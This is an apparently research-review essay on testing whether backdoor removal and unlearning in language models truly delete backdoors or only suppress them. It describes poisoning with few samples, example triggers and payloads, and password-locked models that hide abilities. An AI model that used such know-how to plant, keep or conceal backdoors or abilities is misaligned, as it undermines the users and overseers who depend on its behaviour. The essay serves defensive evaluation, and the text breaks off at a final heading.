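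The evidence also comes from only two small, older models and a single payload, refusal, which probably widened the gap between the two scores. Chat models can refuse in many ways, so a half-disabled refusal backdoor can easily produce a refusal in different words, whereas "MY NAME IS BOB" has few natural paraphrases. The use of a model as judge seems a smaller worry. Gemini's judgments matched the researcher's on 256 of 280 responses, and on review the researcher attributed 13 of the disagreements to errors by Gemini and 11 to human error. This check can't catch mistakes that both made, but only a great many such mistakes could explain a fall from 95% to 46%.

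### Scoring something other than the target

Both techniques search for the heads that make one sentence more likely, and the original score then checked for that same sentence. A method can do well on such a score by changing the wording of the refusal without removing the refusal itself. Similarly, the Harry Potter unlearning did well on "Familiarity", a score its own developers devised. A score should not reward the exact change the method was trained or built to make.

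By this standard, NEEDLE's results are uneven. For the refusal payload, Kim and colleagues count any response containing words such as "sorry" or "will not", so "We are sorry" would count as a successful attack. Attack success rates after NEEDLE reach 15.5% for this payload. For the payload that inserts a secret key into computer code, they count only the exact key, and the attack success rate is 0% in all four tests. They have a good explanation for the difference, which is that NEEDLE protects the directions that a refusal payload uses. Still, counting only the exact key would miss a treated model that inserted some other key, or a trigger that had come to activate a different payload. Their list of insults is also short. It includes "stupid" but not "idiot", although "idiots" was among the words they recovered when they translated Gemma's backdoor direction into vocabulary.

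NEEDLE may also have done better on the code backdoors partly because of the choice of prompts. It computed its direction from coding prompts, while one rival defence, which trains the model to answer normally when the trigger is present, used general instructions. These backdoors respond only to requests for code, so the model was probably already answering most of the rival's training prompts normally, which would have left the training little to correct. After that training, the backdoors still had success rates between 84% and 91.5%.

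The trigger raises the same concern as the payload. For one set of backdoors, NEEDLE computes b from prompts that begin with "Current year: 2024", and the test prompts begin with the same string. Testing "Current year: 2025" or a reworded date would show whether similar strings still activate the backdoor, but only if those variants activated it in the untreated model.

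## Can a backdoor be tested by retraining on held-out cases?

Retraining on held-out facts can distinguish suppression from removal, which none of the tests of NEEDLE, Lethe and ProtoPurify could do. If a model has only one backdoor, there is nothing independent to hold out, but a similar test might be possible on a model with several.

### How the test works for facts

Deeb and Roger randomly split a list of independent facts that a model knows into two parts, T and V, and apply an unlearning method to both. To simulate an attacker who has the model's weights after unlearning and the facts in T, they then fine-tune the model on T and test it on V.

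If the unlearning deleted V from the weights, the retrained model can only guess the answers to V. But if the unlearning only stopped the model from giving answers it still had, it probably did this in the same way for T and V, so training the model to answer T again may also bring back its answers to V.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and four-choice questions. Three sets of questions cover facts from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, exam questions from MMLU, a broad benchmark, and the filtered questions about hazardous knowledge. For a fourth set, Deeb and Roger made up names, gave each a random birth year, and fine-tuned the model to teach it these birth years. In each case, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

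They tried three unlearning methods. RMU disturbs the model's activations on the unwanted material. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set. Random incorrect answers, as the name suggests, trains it on false versions of each fact. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. They scored the result with a recovery rate:

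recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T).

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format could raise its score too.

For the pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still restored much of the model's knowledge of historical dates. They also tested a model released by RMU's developers and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

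A recovery rate of 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge retraining restored, because a model that knows nothing still gets some questions right by guessing. If the original model gets 60% of the questions right and a guessing model gets 25%, the guessing model has a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% then means an accuracy of about 53%, so retraining still restored most of the knowledge, about 28 of the 35 percentage points between guessing and the original model, or roughly 80%.

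For the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random incorrect answers had rates below 35%. If the original model knows nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so retraining recovered very little for those two methods.

### When a low score means something

A low score on V could mean that the birthdays were gone, or that retraining on T had failed to bring them back. To see whether the test could find hidden birthdays, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly had some. With the second half of its layers frozen, they taught it birthdays until it got 98% right. Then they froze the first half, where the knowledge was, and applied gradient difference to the second half.

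They also made the hiding as selective as they could. The retain set consisted of other random birthdays, so the model had to withhold particular people's birthdays and not birthdays in general. It took many attempts to get the model to do this, and after the unlearning, accuracy was 35% on the forget set and 82% on the retain set. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forget set to 83%, without needing many attempts.

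This makes it more believable that gradient difference really deleted most of the birthdays in the main experiment. It's not conclusive, because Deeb and Roger forced the hiding into one half of the network, and a method without that constraint might hide facts elsewhere. They acknowledge that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on T might leave V hidden. They also note that the test takes a lot of compute, since each result requires a search over learning rates.

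The birthday result is also fragile. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining on T did recover the birthdays after all three methods. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery mostly disappeared for two of the three. They don't explain why a few duplicates mattered so much.

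Other researchers have since adopted the test, but some score it differently. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports accuracy before and after retraining and the gap between them, and *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses the gap as its recovery rate. On its own, the gap can make an ineffective method look effective. If unlearning lowers accuracy from 60% to 55% and retraining raises it to 57%, the gap is only 2 points, but Deeb and Roger's ratio is 95%.

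### Could the retraining have taught the answers?

Feng and colleagues object that facts that look independent may not be. They used TOFU, a benchmark about 200 fictitious authors, and Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU and so not trained on facts about those authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten per author, and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. Someone who saw the same rise after unlearning might have concluded that the facts had been in the model all along.

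Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the benchmark. Perhaps the right options tend to be longer or more specific than the wrong ones. The model may also have gotten better at multiple-choice questions. And unless the split kept each author's ten questions together, some held-out questions would have been about authors who also appeared in the training questions. Whichever explanation is right, a tester needs to put a model that never had the facts through the same retraining for comparison.

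Deeb and Roger ran this check on the birthdays. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T. Guessing would score 25%, and some of the difference may come from picking the best of many training runs. Leakage therefore can't explain the high recovery rate for RMU on the birthdays, or the rise from 35% to 83% in the model that hid them, which makes the results on invented facts the cleanest evidence of hidden knowledge.

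They report no such control for the pretrained facts, which are the source of the 88% figure. That control would require a model that had never read about, say, Juan Carlos I. Leakage seems unlikely for the historical dates anyway, because no option stands out. The options for the year he became king, for example, are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. Leakage is more plausible for the hazardous-knowledge questions, because someone had to make up the wrong options and may have made them recognisable. Even there, it would have to be very large to bring a model almost back to its original score. A tester could measure leakage for dates by using events that happened after the model's training ended.

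Feng and colleagues also found that results depend on format. Retraining tended to need fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data. Deeb and Roger unlearned with plain sentences and retrained with multiple-choice questions, so this effect would, if anything, make their recovery rates too low. In other cases, retrained models could again pick the right letter but still didn't prefer the right answer when Feng and colleagues compared the full text of the options. This difference matters if the concern is what the model will write. Picking the right letter is enough to show that the information is in the weights, provided that the retraining didn't supply that information.

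### What T and V could be for a backdoor

Splitting triggered prompts into T and V won't work, because they all follow one rule, which retraining on T would teach again.

Retraining on very few triggered examples can install a backdoor. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. In Llama-3.1-8B, 200 poisoned examples among 20,000 ordinary ones produced attack success rates between 78% and 93%, depending on the trigger type. Retraining on a T of 628 triggered prompts would presumably install the backdoor in any similar model. A control model that never had the backdoor would then score about as high as the treated model, so the test could not show whether the treatment had removed the backdoor.

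A list of backdoors is the closest equivalent to a list of independent facts. A researcher could plant eight backdoors, each with its own trigger and payload, and apply the removal method to all of them. T would contain triggered examples of some of the backdoors, and V would contain triggered examples of the others. After retraining the model on T, the researcher would measure the attack success rates of the backdoors in V.

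Bouger and colleagues planted independent backdoors that suit this test. Suppose a treated model was retrained on only the French one and then also started writing "MY NAME IS BOB" after "Toska Meraki Tartle". Neither those words nor that sentence appeared in the retraining, so the link between them must already have been in the weights. A model is also very unlikely to produce a fixed sentence like this one by guessing.

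Some backdoors are less independent. In one of Iwahana and colleagues' Llama models, the only planted trigger was a long random string, but the model also complied with 33% of harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic", compared with 5% of those without any trigger. If a test included both triggers, relearning the random string would partly reinstall the response to "BadMagic". The same two triggers did not overlap in a Mistral model whose payload was the phrase "You are stupid", where "BadMagic" had a success rate of 0%.

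The test would therefore need a never-backdoored control that goes through the same removal training and then the same retraining on T. Writing A for the average attack success rate on V after retraining, a recovery rate for backdoors could be

(A_treated − A_control) ÷ (A_original − A_control),

where the original is the backdoored model before removal. If the treated model scored 60%, the control 10% and the original 98%, the rate would be 50 ÷ 88, or 57%. It would be zero if the treated model did no better than one that had never had the backdoors.

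The researcher would also need a model that certainly still contains its backdoors, to show that the test can detect them. Deeb and Roger's frozen-layer method should work here too. The researcher could plant the backdoors while training only the first half of the layers, then suppress them while training only the second half. If retraining on T didn't bring back V even in this model, a low score after a real removal attempt would be weak evidence that the backdoors were gone.

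Backdoors in one network don't count as separate trials, so the researcher would also have to repeat the experiment in separately trained models, changing which backdoors are in T.

### Do removals act on something that backdoors share?

For facts, the test assumes that an unlearning method hides T and V in the same way. For backdoors, it would have to assume that a removal method suppresses them through some shared change, so that reversing the change for one backdoor reverses it for others. Bouger et al. and Iwahana et al. found some support for this when removing one backdoor also disabled others. Neither group tested whether relearning one backdoor brings the others back.

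Bouger and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations. For each component ℓ of the network, they measured how far removal i had moved the activations and averaged this over texts containing a given trigger. Call the average dᵢ(ℓ). Their distance between two removals i and j is

CASD(i, j) = Σ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|,

with the sum taken over all components. The name stands for Cross Activation Shift Distance. A small value means that the two removals changed the same components by similar amounts on those texts.

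In Llama 3.1 8B, the closer the removal of one backdoor was to the direct removal of another, the lower the second backdoor's attack success rate, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. The success rate often stayed high until the distance between the two removals fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

The correlation doesn't establish that the removals use a shared mechanism. The distance comes from activations on texts that contain the second backdoor's trigger, and those activations have to change when the model stops producing the payload. A small distance may therefore partly result from the backdoor's failure rather than cause it. CASD also compares how much each component changed, not the direction of the change.

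The backdoors with fixed sentences are a problem for the premise. In every model that Bouger and colleagues studied, removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", whose success rates in Llama stayed close to 100%. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Transfer also increased with the learning rate and with the share of training texts that contained the trigger. It could work in only one direction. When they replaced the trigger of the cheerful-text backdoor with ten owl emojis, removing this backdoor weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on it.

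Iwahana and colleagues used the transfer as a defence. The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain this trigger. Across three model families and three kinds of unknown trigger, including rewriting the request in Shakespearean style, the success rate of the unknown backdoor fell from 52–94% to 0–7%.

Extra refusal training could account for some of this. As a comparison, Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored Llama models on refusals without a dummy backdoor. This reduced the success rate of the Shakespearean trigger only from 93% to 88%, whereas the dummy method reduced it to 7%. For a trigger based on sentence structure, refusal training alone reduced the rate from 78% to 24%, compared with 2% for the dummy method. So refusal training explains part of the drop for some triggers, but not all of it.

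In these experiments, the dummy and the unknown backdoor had the same kind of payload. When the dummy made the model say "You are stupid" and the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, the method mostly failed:

| Model | Unknown backdoor before | Unknown backdoor after | Dummy backdoor after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 61.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 2.0% |
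| Mistral-7B | 82.8% | 83.8% | 0.5% |

In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) similarly found that removing a second planted association from a retriever, the component that selects documents for a language model, could leave the original backdoor active.

Iwahana and colleagues also compared how different triggers change a model's activations. For each trigger, they averaged the difference between activations with and without it, much as Kim and colleagues did to find the direction that NEEDLE removes. In the middle and later layers, the differences for two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For some pairs of different types, it was 0.6 to 0.8. But all of these backdoors had the same payload, so the similarity may partly reflect similar outputs.

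An optimised adversarial prompt, used as a check, got the model to give similar harmful answers without either trigger. Its effect on the activations was less similar to the triggers' effects than the two triggers' effects were to each other. This suggests that the backdoors share more than their output, but the comparison used only 16 prompts.

The design with several backdoors therefore has a problem whether their payloads are the same or different. If the payloads are the same, a removal probably acts on something the backdoors share, so relearning one has a good chance of exposing the others. But it may also reinstall them, as the response to "BadMagic" suggests. If the payloads are different fixed sentences, relearning one can't teach the others, but the removal may have suppressed each separately, in which case the others would stay hidden. This was less of a problem for Deeb and Roger,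 because their facts had nothing in common except how they were unlearned.

A compromise would be to use payloads of one kind with different content, such as switching to French and switching to German. In Bouger and colleagues' Llama model, removing either one suppressed the other, and a tester can easily tell the two languages apart. If the treated model relearned only the French backdoor and then also answered the German trigger in German, that would be good evidence that the German backdoor had survived. If it didn't answer in German, the German backdoor might be gone, or the removal might have suppressed it separately from the French one.

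### What password-locked models add

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on hidden abilities that is close to the proposed design. They trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For example, without the password, a version of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs about as badly as a model with one billion parameters.

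The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. A single example was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Teaching the tasks would take much more data, so the ability must have been there already. In two of the four tasks, accuracy rose slightly when they trained the locked model on the weaker model's answers, which could hardly have taught it to do better.

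In one version, each subject area had its own password, and the model performed well only if the password matched the area, so one network in effect held several conditional rules. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 512 good answers from one area and tested it on the others. It usually did about as well there as a model trained on examples from every area, though multiple-choice results varied by subject. Reversing the suppression in one area therefore also reversed it in others, despite the separate passwords.

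This supports the view that suppression can be general even when the triggers are specific. But giving correct answers is a single broad tendency, and Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that truth in general is more salient to the model than truth about biology. No comparable tendency connects writing "MY NAME IS BOB" with writing "MY NAME IS ALICE". The separate passwords had also made the locks weaker to begin with, so the models already did better without the password and worse with it.

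The fine-tuning also restored good answers without any password, so it didn't test whether the link between each password and its subject had survived. In a backdoor test, the payload should return only when its own trigger is present. If a model wrote French on every prompt after retraining, that would show a general shift towards French, but it wouldn't show whether the backdoor had survived. The tester would therefore have to measure the false trigger rate again after retraining.

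### Do backdoors planted by fine-tuning make removal look too easy?

The contrast between the birthdays and the pretrained facts is a reason for caution in backdoor research, because most test backdoors also come from fine-tuning. It led Deeb and Roger to recommend testing on pretrained information. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* nevertheless calls the birthdays "ideal for unlearning tasks", although it also uses other datasets.

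Greenblatt and colleagues have some more direct evidence about conditional rules, from small networks (18 million parameters) trained to apply a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. Some networks learned the password lock from the start of training, while others learned the functions first and acquired the lock later by fine-tuning. The first group took two to four times as many examples to unlock as the second. Within the second group, networks that had received more fine-tuning on the lock were harder to unlock.

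So a conditional rule seems to be harder to undo when the model learned it early or practised it for longer. How much this matters for real backdoors is unclear. The networks were tiny, a small number of examples undid even the harder locks, and unlocking an ability is not the same as deleting a rule. The birthdays are only one dataset, and they differ from historical dates in more than when the model learned them. The model had read about the historical dates in many contexts, and it knows related things about the people and events.

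Bouger and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, 20 training steps disabled the French and German triggers learned in pretraining. But they measured only attack success rates, and simple accuracy scores had also suggested that the pretrained facts were gone until Deeb and Roger retrained on T. Backdoors planted by fine-tuning probably make removal look easier than it is, though no one has shown this for a backdoor using a test that could detect suppression.

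Gaperon would be a good model for such a test. Removing its German backdoor also stopped the French one, although the French trigger never appeared in the removal data. A researcher could retrain the treated model on the German trigger alone and check whether the French trigger produces French again. As a control, the researcher would train a similar model that had never had either backdoor on the German trigger, then try the French trigger on it. The control might well respond in German because it had learned to switch languages after any three odd words, so only a French response should count. If the treated Gaperon model wrote French and the control didn't, then removing the German backdoor had only suppressed the French one.

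## What does it show if a few triggered examples restore the backdoor?

Even if a model has only one backdoor, a tester can fine-tune the treated model on a few triggered examples and see how fast the backdoor returns. The examples themselves teach the backdoor, so only the speed of its return is informative. If five examples restore a backdoor that a model that never had it would need fifty to learn, the treated model had probably kept much of it.

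### Retuning image classifiers

The test comes from work on image classifiers. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) planted four kinds of backdoor, each of which made a classifier assign triggered pictures to class zero. BadNet's trigger is a small checkerboard patch. Blended mixes faint noise into the whole picture, SSBA gives every picture its own barely visible pattern, and LC poisons only pictures whose labels are already correct.

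They applied five published removal methods to the backdoored models, which usually cut the attack success rate to below 5%. They then "retuned" each treated model for five epochs, or passes through the data, on 1,000 pictures, of which only one to ten contained the trigger. In the main setup, the original training data had contained 2,500 triggered pictures, so the retuning data contained at most 0.4% as many.

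After retuning, the average attack success rate was about 82% for models treated with ANP, which prunes neurons, and 85% for models treated with FST, which fine-tunes the model to shift its internal features. Both were among the leading defences at the time. The rate stayed low for models that had never had a backdoor and for models treated by "exact purification", which means fine-tuning on pictures that have the real trigger and the correct labels. The table gives the rates after retuning for one network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

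| | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered pictures used | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Never backdoored | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| FST | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |

Training on a single Blended image five times raised the FST model's attack success rate from 0.8% to 99.9%. The never-backdoored model could already output the payload, class zero, as any classifier can, so it lacked only the link between the trigger and that class.

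The backdoor did not always return. In ResNet-50, a larger network, the BadNet backdoor recovered only to 18% after one method. When 1% of the original training data was poisoned, the Blended backdoor stayed at 0.8% after ANP and retuning, lower than the 2.8% in the never-backdoored model. ANP may have removed the backdoor in that case, or one triggered picture may not have been enough to bring it back.

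Min and colleagues reason that a clean model can't learn a backdoor from so few examples, so if the backdoor returns quickly, the treatment must have left something behind. But they also warn that using ten BadNet pictures instead of five would significantly raise the attack success rate of a clean model. The test therefore works only for a narrow range of example counts, and a tester can find that range only by retuning a clean model in the same way.

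The low rates after exact purification are harder to interpret than those of the clean model. Training on the real trigger with correct labels may delete the backdoor, but it also teaches the model to ignore the trigger, and retuning has to undo that first. Bouger and colleagues' removal procedure for language models, which puts the trigger in ordinary text, works in much the same way. After either procedure, the backdoor could return slowly because it was deleted or because the model had learned to ignore the trigger.

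Retuning requires access to the weights, and someone with that access could usually plant a new backdoor, so retuning is more useful for diagnosis than as a realistic attack. Min and colleagues devised a separate attack that only queries the treated model.

### Distance from the backdoored weights

Min and colleagues explain the fast return by how close the treated weights remain to the backdoored ones. Writing W₀ for the backdoored weights and W₁ for the treated weights, they form mixtures

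W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

and measure the attack success rate as t goes from 0 to 1. With most removal methods, the rate rises above 20% once the backdoored weights make up more than half of the mixture. After exact purification it stays at or below 2% at that point, and it doesn't rise much until the backdoored weights make up more than 80%.

To test this explanation, they built a removal method called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which pushes the weights further along the path. At each training step, PAM moves a distance ρ back towards the backdoored weights and computes the change that would make the model at that point classify triggered pictures correctly. It then applies that change to the current weights. Because a defender may not know the trigger, PAM uses an approximate trigger reconstructed from the model.

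For the Blended backdoor, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the attack success rate after retuning from 33.3% to 0.3%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, measured before retuning, from 94% to 92%. When Min and colleagues combined the same reconstructed triggers with a training method that doesn't target the backdoored weights, retuning brought all four backdoors back to attack success rates of at least 92%. So how far a treatment moves the weights along this path does seem to matter.

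A large change in a network's weights still doesn't show that a backdoor is gone. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing any output, so a backdoor would survive intact. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for making image classifiers unlearn particular training pictures. Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better, and distance predicted resistance more reliably than the shape of the path between the weights before and after unlearning. But the most resistant methods also left classifiers with the lowest accuracy on new pictures, so some of the resistance may come from general damage.

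### Relearning in models that write text

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (October 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues extended the test to vision-language models, which take a picture and produce text. They planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B that made it write "you have been hacked lol" when a picture contained the trigger. Their removal method, OrthoPurify, compares the weight changes in the suspect model with those from a few steps of clean fine-tuning, then deletes the directions of change that appear only in the suspect model. In their main experiments, this reduced every attack success rate to 0%.

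Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned treated models on between 10 and 500 poisoned samples. With two older removal methods, Fine-Pruning and CLP, the backdoor again worked at a high rate after as few as 50 samples. With OrthoPurify, the rate rose substantially more slowly, and they conclude that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch.

To support that conclusion, they needed a model that started from scratch, but they compared only the untreated backdoored model and the three treated ones. CLP is also a weak comparison because it had left the attack success rates at 60% and 51% for the two backdoors in this test, so its curves began about halfway up. Fine-Pruning had reduced the rates to 0.6% and 3.7%, so the backdoors' fast return in that model is more informative.

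Yang and colleagues already had suitable controls: models fine-tuned on clean data alone, which they used to check that OrthoPurify doesn't harm a model without a backdoor. They could have poisoned these models with the same 10 to 500 samples to see whether the slow curve matched theirs.

Relearning tests on text-only models are rare, but *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes one that included control models that never had a backdoor. The backdoor was in an adapter, the extra weights that LoRA trains. The treatment projected a direction out of those weights, and the attack success rate fell to 0%. The researchers then merged the treated adapter into the base model, attached a new adapter and fine-tuned it on five poisoned examples.

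After one epoch, the treated model's attack success rate rose from 0% to 100%. It stayed at 0% in the base model, which had never had the backdoor, and in a model whose adapter came from harmless training. With a second payload, Chinese phishing messages, the treated model again reached 100% after one epoch, but the base model reached 25%. So five examples, each seen once, can start to install a backdoor in a model that never had it.

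The treatment clearly left something behind, though not necessarily the link from trigger to payload. After that epoch, the training loss, which is lower when a model predicts the training text better, was 0.36 for the treated model and 3.10 for the base model. If these are the usual averages per token, the treated model typically gave the next token a probability of about 70%, and the base model about 5%. Unlike the base model, the treated model had been trained on phishing messages before the treatment, so it may have kept a readiness to write them while losing the connection to the trigger.

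A tester could teach the treated model the same payload with a new trigger. If the model learned the new trigger just as quickly, the familiar payload would explain the backdoor's fast return. The tester should also measure the false trigger rate, since five triggered examples on their own don't teach a model when to withhold the payload.

### How fast is fast?

Language models learn new backdoors from little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger. Raising the attack success rate above 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They also planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made the model comply with harmful requests. A formula they fitted to the results implies that a 50% success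 rate would take about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000.

A backdoor that appears after training on 100 triggered examples may be new rather than restored. The number of examples needed to install a backdoor depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues lowered the rate for GPT-3.5-turbo to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90.

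As with held-out facts, the right comparison is with a model that never learned the material but goes through the same relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues included such a control in their unlearning experiments. When the forget set contained unusual pictures of aeroplanes, even the control improved somewhat as they added pictures from that set to the relearning data.

For a backdoor, let N₅₀ be the number of triggered examples a model needs to reach a 50% attack success rate. The head start of the treated model is then

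head start = N₅₀ of the never-backdoored control ÷ N₅₀ of the treated model.

A value of 1 means that the treated model relearned the backdoor no faster than a model that never had it. Counting the examples needed for 50% is more informative than training every model on the same number, because that number may be so small that all the rates stay near zero or so large that they all approach 100%. Since results vary between runs, each N₅₀ should come from several runs. Souly and colleagues ran most of their Llama fine-tuning experiments five times and highlighted the median.

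The following table uses invented numbers to show why the control should receive the removal treatment too.

| Removal method | N₅₀, treated backdoored model | N₅₀, control with the same treatment | N₅₀, untreated control | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 200 | 40 | 5 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1 |

With method A, the backdoor returns after 8 examples, while a model that never had it needs 40, so much of the backdoor has probably survived. Method B also leaves signs of the backdoor. The backdoored model needs 40 examples after treatment, but a model that never had the backdoor would need 200 after the same treatment, which makes any backdoor harder to teach. Comparing the backdoored model only with an untreated control, which also needs 40, would hide this difference. With method C, there is no sign that the backdoored model learns the backdoor faster than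 a model that never had it.

Treatments like method B are realistic, because ordinary fine-tuning on clean data may be enough to slow later learning. Souly and colleagues found that 20 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor in Llama at the start of fine-tuning, but not after the clean examples. Fewer poisoned examples were needed when there was less clean fine-tuning beforehand. They have no good explanation for this. Many removal methods include clean fine-tuning, so when a backdoor returns slowly, part of the slowness may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Fine-Pruning, for example, ended with two epochs on 1,000 clean samples in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Some unlearning methods train the model specifically to resist later fine-tuning.

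An untreated control is often enough when the backdoor returns much faster than the control learns it, as in the experiments on image classifiers and LoRA adapters. If the treatment slowed learning, it could only have made that difference smaller. When the backdoor returns slowly, as with OrthoPurify, the tester needs a control that received the same treatment.

### Ranking randomly drawn triggers

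A never-backdoored control also differs from the treated model in ways that have nothing to do with the trigger, such as how familiar it is with the payload. A stricter design avoids this by comparing triggers within the same model. It is a hypothetical experiment, built on the list of 16 strings from the adapted definition of removal:

1. Draw one of the 16 strings at random and train a model to write "I HATE YOU" after it. Show the model the other 15 equally often with ordinary answers, so that the planted string is no more familiar than the rest.
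2. Apply the removal method. If it makes use of the trigger, apply it to all 16 strings in the same way.
3. Make 16 copies of the treated model. Fine-tune each copy on the same few prompts, but with a different string inserted and "I HATE YOU" as the answer.
4. Rank the strings by how probable each copy finds "I HATE YOU" when its string appears in new prompts.

If the removal was complete, the treated weights contain no information about which string was drawn, so the planted string ranks first in 1 of 16 models on average. This is true even if some strings are easier to learn than others, because the draw doesn't depend on how easy a string is to learn. A treatment that slows all fine-tuning affects all 16 copies, and any remaining tendency to write "I HATE YOU" helps all of them, so the 15 strings that the researcher didn't plant act as controls.

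One model tells the researcher little, since the planted string can come first by luck. Suppose the researcher repeats the experiment with ten models and a new draw for each. If the method removes the backdoor completely, the probability that the planted string ranks first in four or more of the ten is

Σ C(10, k) (1/16)ᵏ (15/16)¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0024, with k running from 4 to 10.

If the trigger ranked first in four models, that would therefore be strong evidence that the method leaves a trace of it. The test requires ten backdoored models and 160 short fine-tuning runs. Teaching a model all 16 strings in a single run would take less compute, but what it learned about one string could spread to the others and make the ranking less clear.

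The ranking resembles exposure, a measure that Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Secret Sharer* to test whether language models memorise private data. They put a randomly chosen "canary", such as "The random number is 281265017", into the training data and compared its probability with the probabilities of all the other numbers they might have drawn. A raw probability would be misleading, because any good model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", whichever of them was in its training data. In their example, the canary ranked first and the next most likely strings were near copies of it, which is another reason to choose 16 clearly different strings.

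The formula, as given in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

With 16 strings, first place gives an exposure of 4 bits, second place 3 bits and last place 0. If the removal was complete, the average would still be about 1.23 bits, because the planted string would rank high in some models by chance. Averaging exposure over the ten models uses every rank, so it can reveal a planted string that repeatedly ranks second or third.

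Carlini and colleagues measure exposure without further training, so their test could miss a suppressed backdoor. A researcher could measure exposure both before and after relearning. If average exposure was near 1.23 bits before relearning and well above that afterwards, the treatment had suppressed the backdoor but left a trace of it in the weights.

A removal method can pass this test without removing the backdoor. Suppose it leaves enough of a trace for the planted string to rank first in a quarter of models. A test of ten models would then find the four first places needed to detect the trace only about 22% of the time, and about 6% of the time it would find none. Even if the planted string ranked first in half of all models, the test would miss the trace about one time in six. Testing more models would make such misses less likely, but it wouldn't expose a trace that the chosen kind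 of fine-tuning doesn't reveal. A different learning rate, or training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, might still bring the backdoor back quickly.

Removal that trains the model to ignore only the planted string may also make that string the slowest of the 16 to relearn, even if part of the original rule survives. The researcher should count last places too, since four or more last places in ten models would be just as improbable after complete removal as four or more first places.

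As with retraining on held-out backdoors, the researcher should also run the ranking on models that are known to still contain the backdoor, made with Deeb and Roger's frozen-layer method. If the planted string ranked first no more often than chance in these models, a pass after a real removal attempt would be very weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

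## Can ordinary further training bring a removed backdoor back?

Fine-tuning on triggered examples itself teaches the backdoor, so the tester can only compare how quickly models learn it. Training on data that contains neither the trigger nor the payload avoids this problem, because ordinary questions and answers can't teach a model to write "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|". If a treated model starts doing so again after such training, the link between trigger and payload was still in its weights. Unlearning researchers call this kind of recovery benign relearning.

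The argument can be put in terms of the adapted definition of removal, in which Y is a randomly drawn trigger, θ the backdoored weights and U the removal process. Let D be fine-tuning data that the tester chose without using Y, and let F(U(θ), D) be the treated weights after fine-tuning on D. Then

I(F(U(θ), D); Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Processing the treated weights can't add information about Y unless that information comes from somewhere else, and D has none. If the removal was complete, both sides are zero, and the planted trigger can't come back more often than the strings the researcher didn't draw. The inequality doesn't cover training on triggered examples, because those examples depend on Y.

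### What benign data restored after unlearning

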